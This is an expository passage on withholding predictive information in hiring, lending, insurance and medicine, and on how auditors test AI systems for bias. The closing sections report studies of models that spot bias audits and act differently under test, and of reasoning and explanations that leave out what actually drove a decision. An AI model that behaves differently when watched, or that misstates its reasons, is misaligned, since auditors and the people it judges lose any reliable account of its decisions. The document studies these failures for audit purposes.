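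A more conservative remedy takes the decision away from the language model. Basu (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, had models extract specified facts from each case and left the verdict to a fixed scoring rule. Across nine models, this cut the share of decisions that changed with irrelevant details by a median of 49%, and for Kimi K2.5 from 5.5% to zero. It also restores a list of features that people can inspect and dispute, so a company could apply any of the earlier methods to it. But the model still reads the whole text to extract the facts. If it rates the same work history as "strong" under one name and "adequate" under another, the fixed rule will score the two differently.

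### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish rules of conduct that they use in training. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published since February 2025, models should apply the same principles to people of every background. They should generally not treat people differently because of a protected trait unless the law requires it or the trait is directly relevant in context. The standard of relevance is ambiguous here too, because the rule leaves the model to infer that a trait must be more than predictive to count as relevant.

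Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists fairness and equality among the values Claude should weigh. Under the constitution, Claude should also not help operators (the companies that build products on Claude) discriminate illegally against users on the basis of protected characteristics, even if an operator instructs it to. Because this rule is tied to the law, it covers only the grounds that some legislature has listed.

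The protection against operators is also limited to users, the people who converse with Claude. When an employer has a model sort résumés, the employer gives the instructions and the applicant is the subject of a document, so she has to depend on more general parts of the constitution, such as the weight it gives to fairness and to avoiding harm to third parties.

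## What happened when predictive information was withheld

Over the past fifteen years, lawmakers and doctors have removed criminal records, credit reports, old defaults, sex and race from particular decisions, and researchers have measured the effects. Critics of a predictor expect its removal to help the people it counts against. Defenders of accuracy expect decision-makers to rely on cruder clues instead, harming other people, often from the same disadvantaged group. People or fairly simple formulas made most of these decisions, but an AI system that loses a predictor also has to decide without that information.

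### Guessing who has a record

In the United States, "ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about criminal convictions on a job application. Employers may still check later, after the first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional offer in New York City. Supporters hoped the laws would also narrow racial gaps in employment, because Black men are more likely than white men to have a conviction.

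Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending employers in these two places about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men seeking entry-level jobs, before and after the laws took effect in 2015. Each applicant had a distinctively Black or white name, and the researchers decided at random whether he had a felony conviction. Many employers had never asked about convictions, so changes in their callbacks showed how callbacks would have changed without the law.

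Employers that asked were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without a conviction. Slides by Agan (2018) give the callback rates at the employers that had to drop the question:

| | Conviction, before the law | No conviction, before the law | All applicants, after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black name | 8.0% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White name | 8.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |

Before the laws took effect, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants, and afterwards they received 43% more. Once employers could no longer see whether applicants had criminal records, they apparently treated nearly every white applicant as if he had none. White men with convictions gained the most, and Black men without convictions lost about three callbacks in every hundred applications.

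Employers who could not see criminal records called back fewer Black applicants than they would have if they had guessed accurately. An earlier draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. An employer who applied those shares to the old callback rates would call back about 12.1% of Black applicants and 13.8% of white ones, a rate 14% higher. The actual rate for Black applicants was 10.3%, which would match accurate guessing only if about 57% of them had convictions. The calculation is rough because the estimate covers women as well as men, and conviction rates for young men may be higher. But it supports Agan and Starr's conclusion that employers were acting on exaggerated impressions.

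The employers also seem not to have used clues they could legally consider. Some of the fictitious men had an equivalency certificate instead of a high-school diploma, and some had been out of work for a year, but neither significantly changed their callbacks. Race did affect callbacks, although Title VII forbids employers to use it.

An AI screen that never receives a name cannot use it to guess whether an applicant has a criminal record, though it can pick up race from the rest of the résumé. A developer with conviction records to train on could prevent such guessing with Pope and Sydnor's averaging method, which would stop race and its proxies from taking on the weight of the missing record. Ban-the-box laws hide the record from employers but do not control what employers infer without it.

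### From callbacks to jobs

A fictitious applicant cannot be interviewed or hired, so the experiment measures only the first step of hiring. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, measured employment. They used 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households, to compare places that adopted the laws at different times. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the group most likely to have been in prison recently. After a law took effect, Black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job, a fall of 5.1%. The fall for Hispanic men was 2.3 points, though the evidence for it was weaker.

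Other results also fit the guessing explanation. Black men over 34 without degrees became more likely to have jobs, which suggests that employers were avoiding probable ex-prisoners rather than Black workers in general. The losses were smaller where Black people made up more of the population, and larger when national unemployment was high. Employers can more easily pass over a whole group when they have many other applicants.

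Later studies cast doubt on the size of the effect and perhaps on its existence. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. The effect remained in the survey Doleac and Hansen had used but disappeared in the American Community Survey, which is much larger and should have shown an effect of that size.

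Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the period to 2019. They found a fall of three to four points for young Black men up to 2014, a rise of two points after that, and no statistically significant change over the whole period. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs, which affect so few workers that Kaestner and Wang call the effect arguably implausible. Almost no laws covered private employers before 2010.

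Agan and Starr's result is better established, because they controlled everything about the applicants. It shows that some employers guessed from race when choosing whom to call. It is uncertain whether that guessing lowered Black men's employment across the country.

It is also unclear whether the laws helped people with convictions. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, linked earnings records to court records for about 300,000 people in Washington State. In 2013 Seattle barred public and private employers from asking about convictions until after an initial screening. After the law took effect, people released from prison to the Seattle area were no more likely to find work than people released elsewhere in the state, and the comparison could have detected a change of one percentage point. Rose suggests that employers simply ran their checks later, or that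 people with records were already applying to firms willing to hire them. Only 37% of the employers in Agan and Starr's experiment had asked about convictions before the laws.

Ban-the-box laws are therefore a weak test of excluding information, because most of them only delay the use of a criminal record and still allow it in the final decision. The callback experiment suggests that delay alone can lead employers to guess who has a record.

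### Credit reports in hiring

By 2016 eleven US states limited employers' use of credit reports, with exceptions for jobs such as managing money. Bartik and Nelson (2025) found in *Deleting a Signal* that these bans lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points. Black workers who were hired became 4 percentage points more likely to lose the job involuntarily.

Bartik and Nelson attribute the result to employers' other screening tools being less accurate for Black applicants. They estimate that the standard deviation of errors in interviews and similar screening is about 60% larger for Black applicants than for white ones. A credit report therefore helps a capable Black applicant more, because the employer is less likely to recognize her ability in any other way. This is a version of Phelps's theory of statistical discrimination. It also explains how a group can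 lose from a ban even if its credit scores are lower on average. The effect depends on how much more accurate the banned information was than whatever replaced it.

But the same bans helped people with money problems. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, followed unemployed people in a national survey that asked whether they had recently failed to meet essential expenses. Those who had found jobs at a rate 28% higher after a ban, compared with similar people in states without one. They started work about seven weeks earlier, which was worth roughly $3,700 in earnings. The gain appeared only among people looking for jobs that the bans covered, which makes it more likely that the bans caused it. Their new jobs also lasted longer, so employers did not seem to be hiring worse workers.

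Both findings can be true because the groups overlap only partly. Black applicants with unpaid bills may gain less than those with clean credit reports lose. Friedberg and colleagues had too few Black job-seekers in the ban states to test this. They found no significant change for people without money problems, but that group is much larger, and they could not rule out small losses per person that would together cancel the gains.

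Evidence from neighborhoods is similar. *No More Credit Score*, by Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, finds that after bans on employer credit checks, employment rose among residents of the areas with the lowest credit scores, with the largest gains in better-paid jobs and in government. Employers also asked for more education and experience in their job advertisements. Black workers, people under 22 and people with scores a little above the lowest did relatively worse. *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (2022) finds that vacancies also fell, more in counties where many residents had poor credit and less in occupations where employers had other common ways to judge applicants.

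Evidence from giving employers more information is consistent with this. Doleac and Hansen cite research by Abigail Wozniak, who found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests. Many people had expected the tests to hurt Black applicants, but the tests let those who did not use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have suspected them.

### Old debts disappear

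Lenders in Chile lost a much better predictor in 2012, when the government forced credit bureaus to stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, 21% of adults. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, combined the deleted defaults with the records of every bank borrower. They trained models with and without the defaults to see how each person's predicted risk changed, then tracked borrowing.

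People whose predicted risk fell borrowed 11.8% more after the deletion, and people whose predicted risk rose borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Poorer people who had defaulted gained the most. Poorer people who had not defaulted but had short borrowing histories lost the most, because little else in their files distinguished them from the defaulters.

Suppose the hypothetical lender loses $60 on each default and charges each customer a fee equal to the expected loss. It then has to ignore missed payments but may still take the discount chain into account.

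| Applicant | Fee with both features | Fee without missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Shops at the chain, missed a payment | $27.00 | $15.00 |
| Shops at the chain, no missed payment | $9.00 | $15.00 |
| Shops elsewhere, missed a payment | $10.80 | $4.77 |
| Shops elsewhere, no missed payment | $3.00 | $4.77 |

The careful payer who shops at the chain now pays $6 more because the lender can't tell her apart from her less careful neighbors. Excluding one feature can also give more weight to a more objectionable one. In this case, the lender now relies more on where people shop, which Kevin Johnson objected to.

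In 2017, the US credit bureaus made a smaller deletion, removing public records other than bankruptcies from people's files. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Among people who never had a public record, credit shifted from market segments where such records had been common to segments where they had been rare.

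Neither study settles whether deletion was justified. Liberman and colleagues estimate that borrowers and lenders together lost under several assumptions about how lenders set prices. But their calculation counts a dollar of benefit equally for everyone, and someone who thinks people deserve a fresh start after a default may accept the loss. Scanlon would compare the strongest individual complaints on each side. Careful poor borrowers have a strong complaint, because they did nothing to cause the higher price.

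### Car insurance after the ban on sex

European insurers replaced the information they lost more easily. After the Test-Achats ruling barred them from pricing by sex from December 2012, the gap between men's and women's average car insurance premiums grew in Britain, although lawyers had expected women's insurance to become more expensive. The Guardian's *How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality* (2017) reported figures from the price-comparison site Confused.com showing that men paid £27 more than women when the ban began and £101 more about four years later.

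Insurers may still base prices on a car's power, past claims and occupation, all of which differ between men and women. The economist Stephen McDonald found signs that British insurers' prices for young drivers came to depend more on whether the driver's occupation was mostly male or mostly female. A young man in a male-dominated trade could therefore pay about the same as he would have under the old rules.

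The widening gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The Confused.com figures are averages, so they do not compare men and women with the same car and driving record, and premiums changed for other reasons over those years. They do show that banning the use of a ground does not necessarily make prices equal. That disappoints anyone who wanted equal results, but a driver who objected only to being charged for his sex needs to know whether his occupation predicts accidents in its own right or merely stands in for his sex.

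### Replacing race with a better measurement

The clearest case of a good substitute replacing a withheld predictor comes from medicine. Doctors usually estimate how fast patients' kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in their blood. A widely used equation from 2009 also took account of age, sex and whether the patient was Black. It gave Black patients an estimate about 16% higher than other patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level, because Black people have more creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function. Critics worried that the higher estimates kept some Black patients from getting care.

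According to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*, deleting the race term and leaving the rest of the equation unchanged would class 981,038 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. The equation's developers, led by Lesley Inker, instead fitted a new equation without race in 2021 and compared its estimates with direct measurements of filtration. Filtration is measured in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size, and a result below 60 is one sign of disease.

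| Equation | Typical error for Black patients | Typical error for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so critics had reason to object to its accuracy as well as its fairness. Simply deleting the race term overcorrected. The new equation spreads the error over both groups, in opposite directions. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* objects that the same estimate now corresponds to quite different measured kidney function in Black and non-Black patients. This is true, and it is a consequence of using creatinine without race.

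A different blood test largely avoids the problem. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* notes that estimates from cystatin C, a protein in the blood, do not depend on race or ancestry, though the test costs more and fewer laboratories offer it. Inker's team found that an equation using both creatinine and cystatin C was more accurate than the new creatinine equation, and its errors differed less between the groups. Schurz recommended a similar approach for the woodworking factory, which could test applicants' strength instead of using their sex.

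Other models have no such substitute yet. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) built four models from the records of 4,230 patients to predict whether cancer would return after surgery. Among patients whose cancer returned, the model without race or ethnicity wrongly classed 12.0% of Hispanic patients and 3.1% of white patients as low-risk. Adding race and ethnicity as a predictor changed these figures to 9.2% and 7.9%. The groups were small and the estimates uncertain, and much of the narrowing came from more errors among white patients. Overall, though, the model without race or ethnicity served minority patients worse.

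Withholding race from a model can prevent it from accounting for differences in the quality of people's records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examined colorectal cancer in a large group of people from the American South. A family history of the disease predicted it less well for Black participants, probably because their records of family history were less complete. A model that ignored race treated a blank entry as equally strong evidence of low risk for everyone. When the researchers let the model use race, it classified a larger share of Black participants as high-risk, which would bring more of them in for screening.

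### When a worse result helps

Changing an equation moves people across the thresholds that doctors and officials use to make decisions. Walther, Winkelmayer and Navaneethan (2022), in *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*, applied the old and new kidney equations to a national health survey with 39,156 participants and estimated that 5.5 million adults would change stage. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* took patients whose lung function doctors had previously compared with that of healthy people of their own racial group, and applied an equation that compares everyone with one worldwide standard.

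| | Moved to a more severe class | Moved to a less severe class |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney, Black adults | 1.0 million | None |
| Kidney, other adults | None | 4.5 million |
| Lung, Black patients | 621 (22.8%) | 7 (0.3%) |
| Lung, white patients | 10 (0.2%) | 1,100 (19.3%) |

The kidney figures are estimates for the whole United States, while the lung figures count patients in one study.

Patients placed in a more severe class of kidney disease can get better care. US transplant programs can put a patient on the active waiting list for a kidney once the estimate falls below 20. In the US Military Health System, the new equation raised the number of Black adults below 20 by 32.6% and lowered the number of other adults below 20 by 28.4%, according to *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*. But doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when kidney function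 is low, so a lower estimate can lead them to withhold a medicine that would have been safe.

*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) used data on 369,077 people to estimate what would happen if the United States stopped adjusting lung-function equations for race. The change would reclassify 8.16 million people's medical impairment ratings and 2.28 million people's eligibility for certain jobs, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Managed Healthcare Executive's *How Switching to Race-Neutral Lung Function Equations Would Affect Disease Classification* (2024) reports that Black veterans would receive $1.1 billion more a year in disability payments and white veterans $524 million less. But 754,000 more Black people would fail the lung standard for firefighters, while 1.27 million more white people would pass it.

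The same lower reading helps a veteran who claims compensation and harms an applicant who wants to fight fires. There is therefore no general answer here to whether removing race protects Black people, even though the readings almost all change in the same direction.

Race-based and race-neutral lung function equations were about equally good at predicting breathing symptoms, new disease and death, according to Physician's Weekly's *Researchers Compare Race-Based, Race-Neutral Lung Function Equations* (2024), so accuracy does not settle the choice between them either. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* provides some evidence for the race-neutral equation. At a single medical center, Black patients whom only the race-neutral equation classed as abnormal had the same later course of lung function as Black patients whom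 both equations classed as abnormal.

Loi and colleagues' distinction between help and burdens suggests treating the two uses differently. A disability office could accept a lower threshold for aid, while a fire department could test directly whether an applicant can carry equipment up several flights of stairs. That test would also protect a white applicant whom the new equation classes as fit but who cannot do the job. Employers covered by ban-the-box laws had no comparable test, because they can't tell when someone applies whether that person will be reliable.

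### Harms that nobody counted

These studies measure callbacks, earnings, loans and disease stages, which are easy to count. Agan and Starr used fictitious applicants, so their study could not show whether the question about convictions led people to abandon the form or humiliated those who answered it. Rose studied real people, but earnings records don't show whether those who still could not find work were at least treated with more respect.

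The kidney studies likewise do not measure what it meant to patients to learn that a laboratory had adjusted their results because they were Black. The old equation allowed only yes or no, so somebody had to decide how to classify a patient with one Black and one white parent. Patients could reasonably object to that even if every estimate had been correct. Evidence on reclassification would not address this objection, even if it showed that reclassification harms no one's health.

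Excluding information can cause the same kind of harm. A Black applicant with a clean record who lost a callback under the new laws could also complain that he was judged by his race, and he could no longer say on the form that he had never been convicted.

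## Checking which grounds a system used

Agan and Starr wrote the job applications and assigned the names themselves, so they could tell that employers were using race. A real applicant sees only her own file and the decision. To find out which grounds an AI system used, someone has to test it, and the result depends on what they test for.

### Four questions about one feature

An auditor may want to know whether a feature was an input, whether changing it changes the decision, whether the system inferred it from other data, or whether outcomes differ between groups. The answers to these questions can differ widely. For example, the second lender, which is not allowed to take group Z into account, could have built any of these four models from the same 1,000 records.

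| | Use everything | Delete Z | Train, then average | Compare with own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Z an input when the model scores a person? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Change in the score if the auditor switches Z | 10 points | None | None | 3 points |
| Part of a recent move's weight that stands in for Z | None | 6 of 11 points | None | None |
| Gap between the groups' average scores | 13 points | 6.6 points | 3 points | None |

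An auditor who reads the list of inputs, or changes Z in a file and gets the same score, will pass the model that deletes Z. But more than half the weight that model gives to a recent move comes from group membership. An auditor who looks only at average scores will pass the model that compares people with their own group, although it gives two people who have both recently moved scores that differ by 3 points because of their group. The same auditor might fault the averaged model, which counts a move only for what the move predicts by itself.

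The switching test matters when a rule bans using Z, and the gap between groups matters when a rule applies an effects test. Reliance on a proxy is the hardest to measure, because the auditor has to train the model once with Z and once without it, then compare the weight each version gives to the move. This requires the training records and everyone's group membership. Yang and Dobbie could do this for drunk-driving charges in New York only because the court records included race.

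### Matched pairs

Researchers used the switching test on human employers before they used it on AI systems. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés with distinctively Black or white names to employers in Boston and Chicago. About 6.5% of the applications with Black names led to a callback, and those with white names led to callbacks about 50% more often. A later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, with about 83,000 applications to large US companies, found a gap of about two percentage points.

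Human employers would notice two identical résumés, so researchers have to vary the details and average over many applications, but a language model can judge the same file twice with only the name changed. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo made the same decision about both candidates in most of the 24,024 pairs, so only the other 1,396 pairs can show an effect of the name. The model advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 of these and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of all pairs.

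If race made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split, where b and c are the two counts:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. Changing the name altered the decision in 5.8% of pairs, but the gap was only 2.1 points because many of the changes canceled out.

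Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, ran a similar test on real mortgage applications. They took 8,373 applications that US lenders had refused in 2023, all from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and gave two versions of each to four small open models. One version was the application as recorded. The other kept the borrower's own finances but replaced the neighborhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area, whose relative income was within 10% of the original.

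Three of the four models refused the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original files and 34.0% of the altered ones. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in refusals, but among the New York files it refused in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic neighborhood and 2.56 for the white one. It cited the vague reason "Other" in 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighborhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighborhood ones. An audit of approval rates alone would have cleared this model. The difference in reasons matters because an applicant can do little with "Other" and a US adverse-action notice has to be specific.

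Asking the models to be fair had mixed results. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighborhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

These gaps are probably larger than those a lender's own system would produce. The files stated the neighborhood's minority share outright and left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. Lenders are also more likely to use larger models than the ones tested.

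Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less with five larger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They changed only the names on job applications, credit files and emergency-room cases, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of their 36 planned comparisons between white and other applicants showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about two of the 36 should look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

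A finding of no difference means little if the audit could not have detected one, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted biases of known size in the rankings. They measured a planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell planted biases of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The advantage of being first on the list was about twice as large as the largest effect of race in the rankings, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

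The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested also recognized the simplest kind of test. When four identical applications differed only in the applicants' names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They responded the same way when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When the applications also varied in quality, the models volunteered that explanation in only 2% of cases. An audit that uses otherwise identical files may therefore measure how a model behaves when it can tell it is being audited.

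The two studies used different models and signals of race, so their results do not contradict each other. Each result holds only for the models, prompts and signals tested. Karvonen and Marks, for example, found gaps only after they added realistic details about the employer.

### What a changed name leaves unchanged

An auditor may test a hiring system by replacing the man's name on a résumé with a woman's and checking whether the score changes. The edited résumé still has no gap from raising children, lists no women's organizations, and describes the work as the man did. A system that penalizes such gaps, memberships, or differences in wording would therefore still pass.

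Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, turned each of 2,484 résumés into versions for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. The versions differed in more than the name. The male version might be "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a technical lead, and the female version "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", a people manager. Five models estimated a salary for each version. Every model's estimates were higher on average for men, by between 1% and 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, gave men $899 more.

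The researchers then used the same descriptions for both genders in 300 résumés to isolate the effect of the name, title and pronouns. Where they could detect an effect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, which a name-swap would have missed. An employer might reply that a technical lead and a people manager do different jobs, and the experiment does not show how much of the wording's effect is a response to gender. An audit's result can also depend on which decision it examines. Gao and colleagues found that most newer models favored women when choosing whom to interview but estimated lower salaries for them.

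A person's way of writing can reveal a trait that the text never mentions. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge recordings of people speaking different dialects. They gave language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and prompted them to judge the writers. Some of the tweets were translations of each other, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

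The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of these writers and 62.1% of the others. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the writers of African American English and 22.8% of the others. Yet when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked directly about African Americans, their strongest associations were all positive. Comparing GPT-3.5 with an earlier version suggested that training on human feedback had improved the direct answers but left the reactions to dialect about the same.

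Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same split. In early 2026, Törnberg tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026). The models were slightly more likely to call a person hireable if the person had a Black name, by 3.1 percentage points on average. They were 30.5 points less likely to call a person hireable if the person's introduction was in African American English instead of standard English. All 19 models showed both differences. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained away the difference between names because they can easily spot a lower score for a name like Lakisha than for one like Emily, while nobody checks for dialect as closely.

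The dialect figure rests on 15 pairs of introductions, and real cover letters may contain fewer features of the dialect. An employer could also say that formal English matters in some jobs, but that defense does not cover a cook or a driver.

A model that reacts to dialect may be responding to more than race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) compares ten models' reactions to texts about housing. Texts in African American English and a Nigerian vernacular both drew more negative adjectives than the same content in standard American English. For standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige in Nigeria, the pattern sometimes reversed. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that bias against African American English grows when a model compares two texts directly, as it would when ranking applicants.

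Auditors can write test pairs that differ in dialect, career breaks, colleges or clubs, but they can test only the signals they think of. They also have to decide whether each signal is part of a trait such as race or sex, or a separate fact about the person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised this problem about switching race or sex in a causal diagram, and it applies equally to editing a résumé.

### Dividing a refusal between features

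A lender might use Shapley values to explain why it refused the woman who had missed a payment and shopped at the discount chain. If it compared her with an applicant who had neither feature, it would list the missed payment first. It could just as well compare her with the average applicant, whose risk is 10%, and would then have 35 percentage points of risk to explain instead of 40.

The software then calculates what the model would predict from only one of her features. If that feature is that she shopped at the chain, the software has to fill in her payment record. Among all applicants, 24% missed a payment, and using that rate gives a risk of 0.76 × 15% + 0.24 × 45% = 22.2%. But the two features are correlated, and 33% of the chain's shoppers missed a payment. Using their rate gives about 25%. Researchers call Shapley values calculated the first way interventional and those calculated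 the second way conditional.

| Convention | Missed payment | Discount chain |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with an applicant who has neither feature | 21.5 points | 18.5 points |
| Compare with the average, fill gaps from all applicants | 17.0 points | 18.0 points |
| Compare with the average, fill gaps from similar applicants | 16.3 points | 18.8 points |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but the main reason for her refusal changes from the missed payment to the chain. A lender that did not want to list the chain first could choose the top row without stating anything false.

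When correlations are stronger, the convention for filling gaps can determine whether a forbidden feature appears at all. The second lender's blind model gives a score of 18% to people who have moved and 7% to everyone else, with an average of 12.5%. A woman in Z who has moved therefore scores 5.5 points above the average. If the software fills gaps from all applicants, it attributes all 5.5 points to the move and none to Z, because the formula does not contain Z.

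If the software fills gaps from similar applicants, adding only the fact that she belongs to Z raises her expected score to 15.8%, since 80% of the group have moved. Averaging over the two orders in which the facts can be added then gives Z 1.65 points and the move 3.85. Zero correctly measures how much the formula responds to Z, while 1.65 is a reasonable measure of how far her group was already reflected in the score. An auditor who receives a chart of feature influences therefore has to find out which method produced it.

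### What would have changed the decision

Counterfactual explanations avoid this division by telling the person what change would have reversed the decision, for example that she would have received the loan with $5,000 more income. In 2020, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan criticized these explanations for relying on hidden assumptions.

A change in a feature is not the same as an action a person can take. An applicant might raise her income by changing jobs, but this would shorten her time with her employer, which the model may also use. Companies usually look for the smallest change that would have changed the decision. This requires a common scale, but the company cannot tell from the data whether earning $5,000 more is harder for her than paying off a credit card. Following the advice may also cause trouble in parts of her life that the lender knows nothing about, and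 the lender may have replaced its model before she applies again. Many different changes would usually have led to a different decision, so the company chooses which one to tell her about.

A counterfactual explanation that lists what an applicant could do differently will leave out her age or race, even though these may be the grounds she most wants to contest.

An explanation can also be true and still be bad advice. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family whose application for US public housing failed because its assets were over the limit and it owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. The explanation from the model Gemma-4-12B included only the first reason, that the assets were over $100,000. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

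Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven sets of rules for computer permissions and US benefits. In six of the seven, when a refusal had two or more independent reasons, correcting just one almost never reversed it. In 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, the strongest models cited enough of them that some change to the cited facts would have reversed the decision.

Overlapping reasons can mislead an auditor in the same way. The hypothetical lender would still refuse the woman if she had only one of her two features. An auditor who changed one feature at a time and recorded only the decisions would conclude that neither mattered. Both did, since the score falls by 30 points when one is changed and by 27 when the other is.

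### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

An auditor who relies on a language model's written reasons can miss the grounds it used. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, 100 times. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, personal traits and age. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, and none of the explanations mentioned gender.

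One method compares how much each fact in a question changes the system's answer with how often the system's explanations cite that fact. If the facts that change the answer more are also cited more often, the explanations are faithful.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In one test, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions but gave other reasons for their answers. The models also gave answers that followed social stereotypes without mentioning the stereotypes.

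In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The exact figures in this and similar studies are uncertain because a grader has to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a finding that the choice of grader alone can shift the rate by up to 30 percentage points.

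Hints in a question are easier to see than the facts that matter in hiring or lending, which often lie in a long file. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models clues to a user's preferences, such as political views, either in a plain summary or in raw material such as e-mails. Every model was less likely to record in its reasoning a decision to follow the preference when it had to infer the preference from raw material. The same happened when the clue came through a tool, such as a search of the user's files, instead of in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. The clues were about the user's wishes rather than an applicant's traits, but a hiring system that retrieves résumés would receive information about applicants in much the same way.

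A system's stated reasons can still help predict its decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps other AI models, acting as observers, predict its next one. The study covered 18 models judging cases such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would quit. With the explanations, the observers corrected between 11% and 37% of the predictions they had got wrong without them.

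But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues found that when models predicted people's incomes, the models' explanations were about 40% more likely to mislead if the person's education differed between the two cases, but no more likely if the person's sex, race or age differed. They did not find that models generally hide their use of protected characteristics. This is reassuring about explanations on average, but an auditor looking for one forbidden ground needs stronger evidence, because an explanation can account for most of a model's behavior and still omit that ground.

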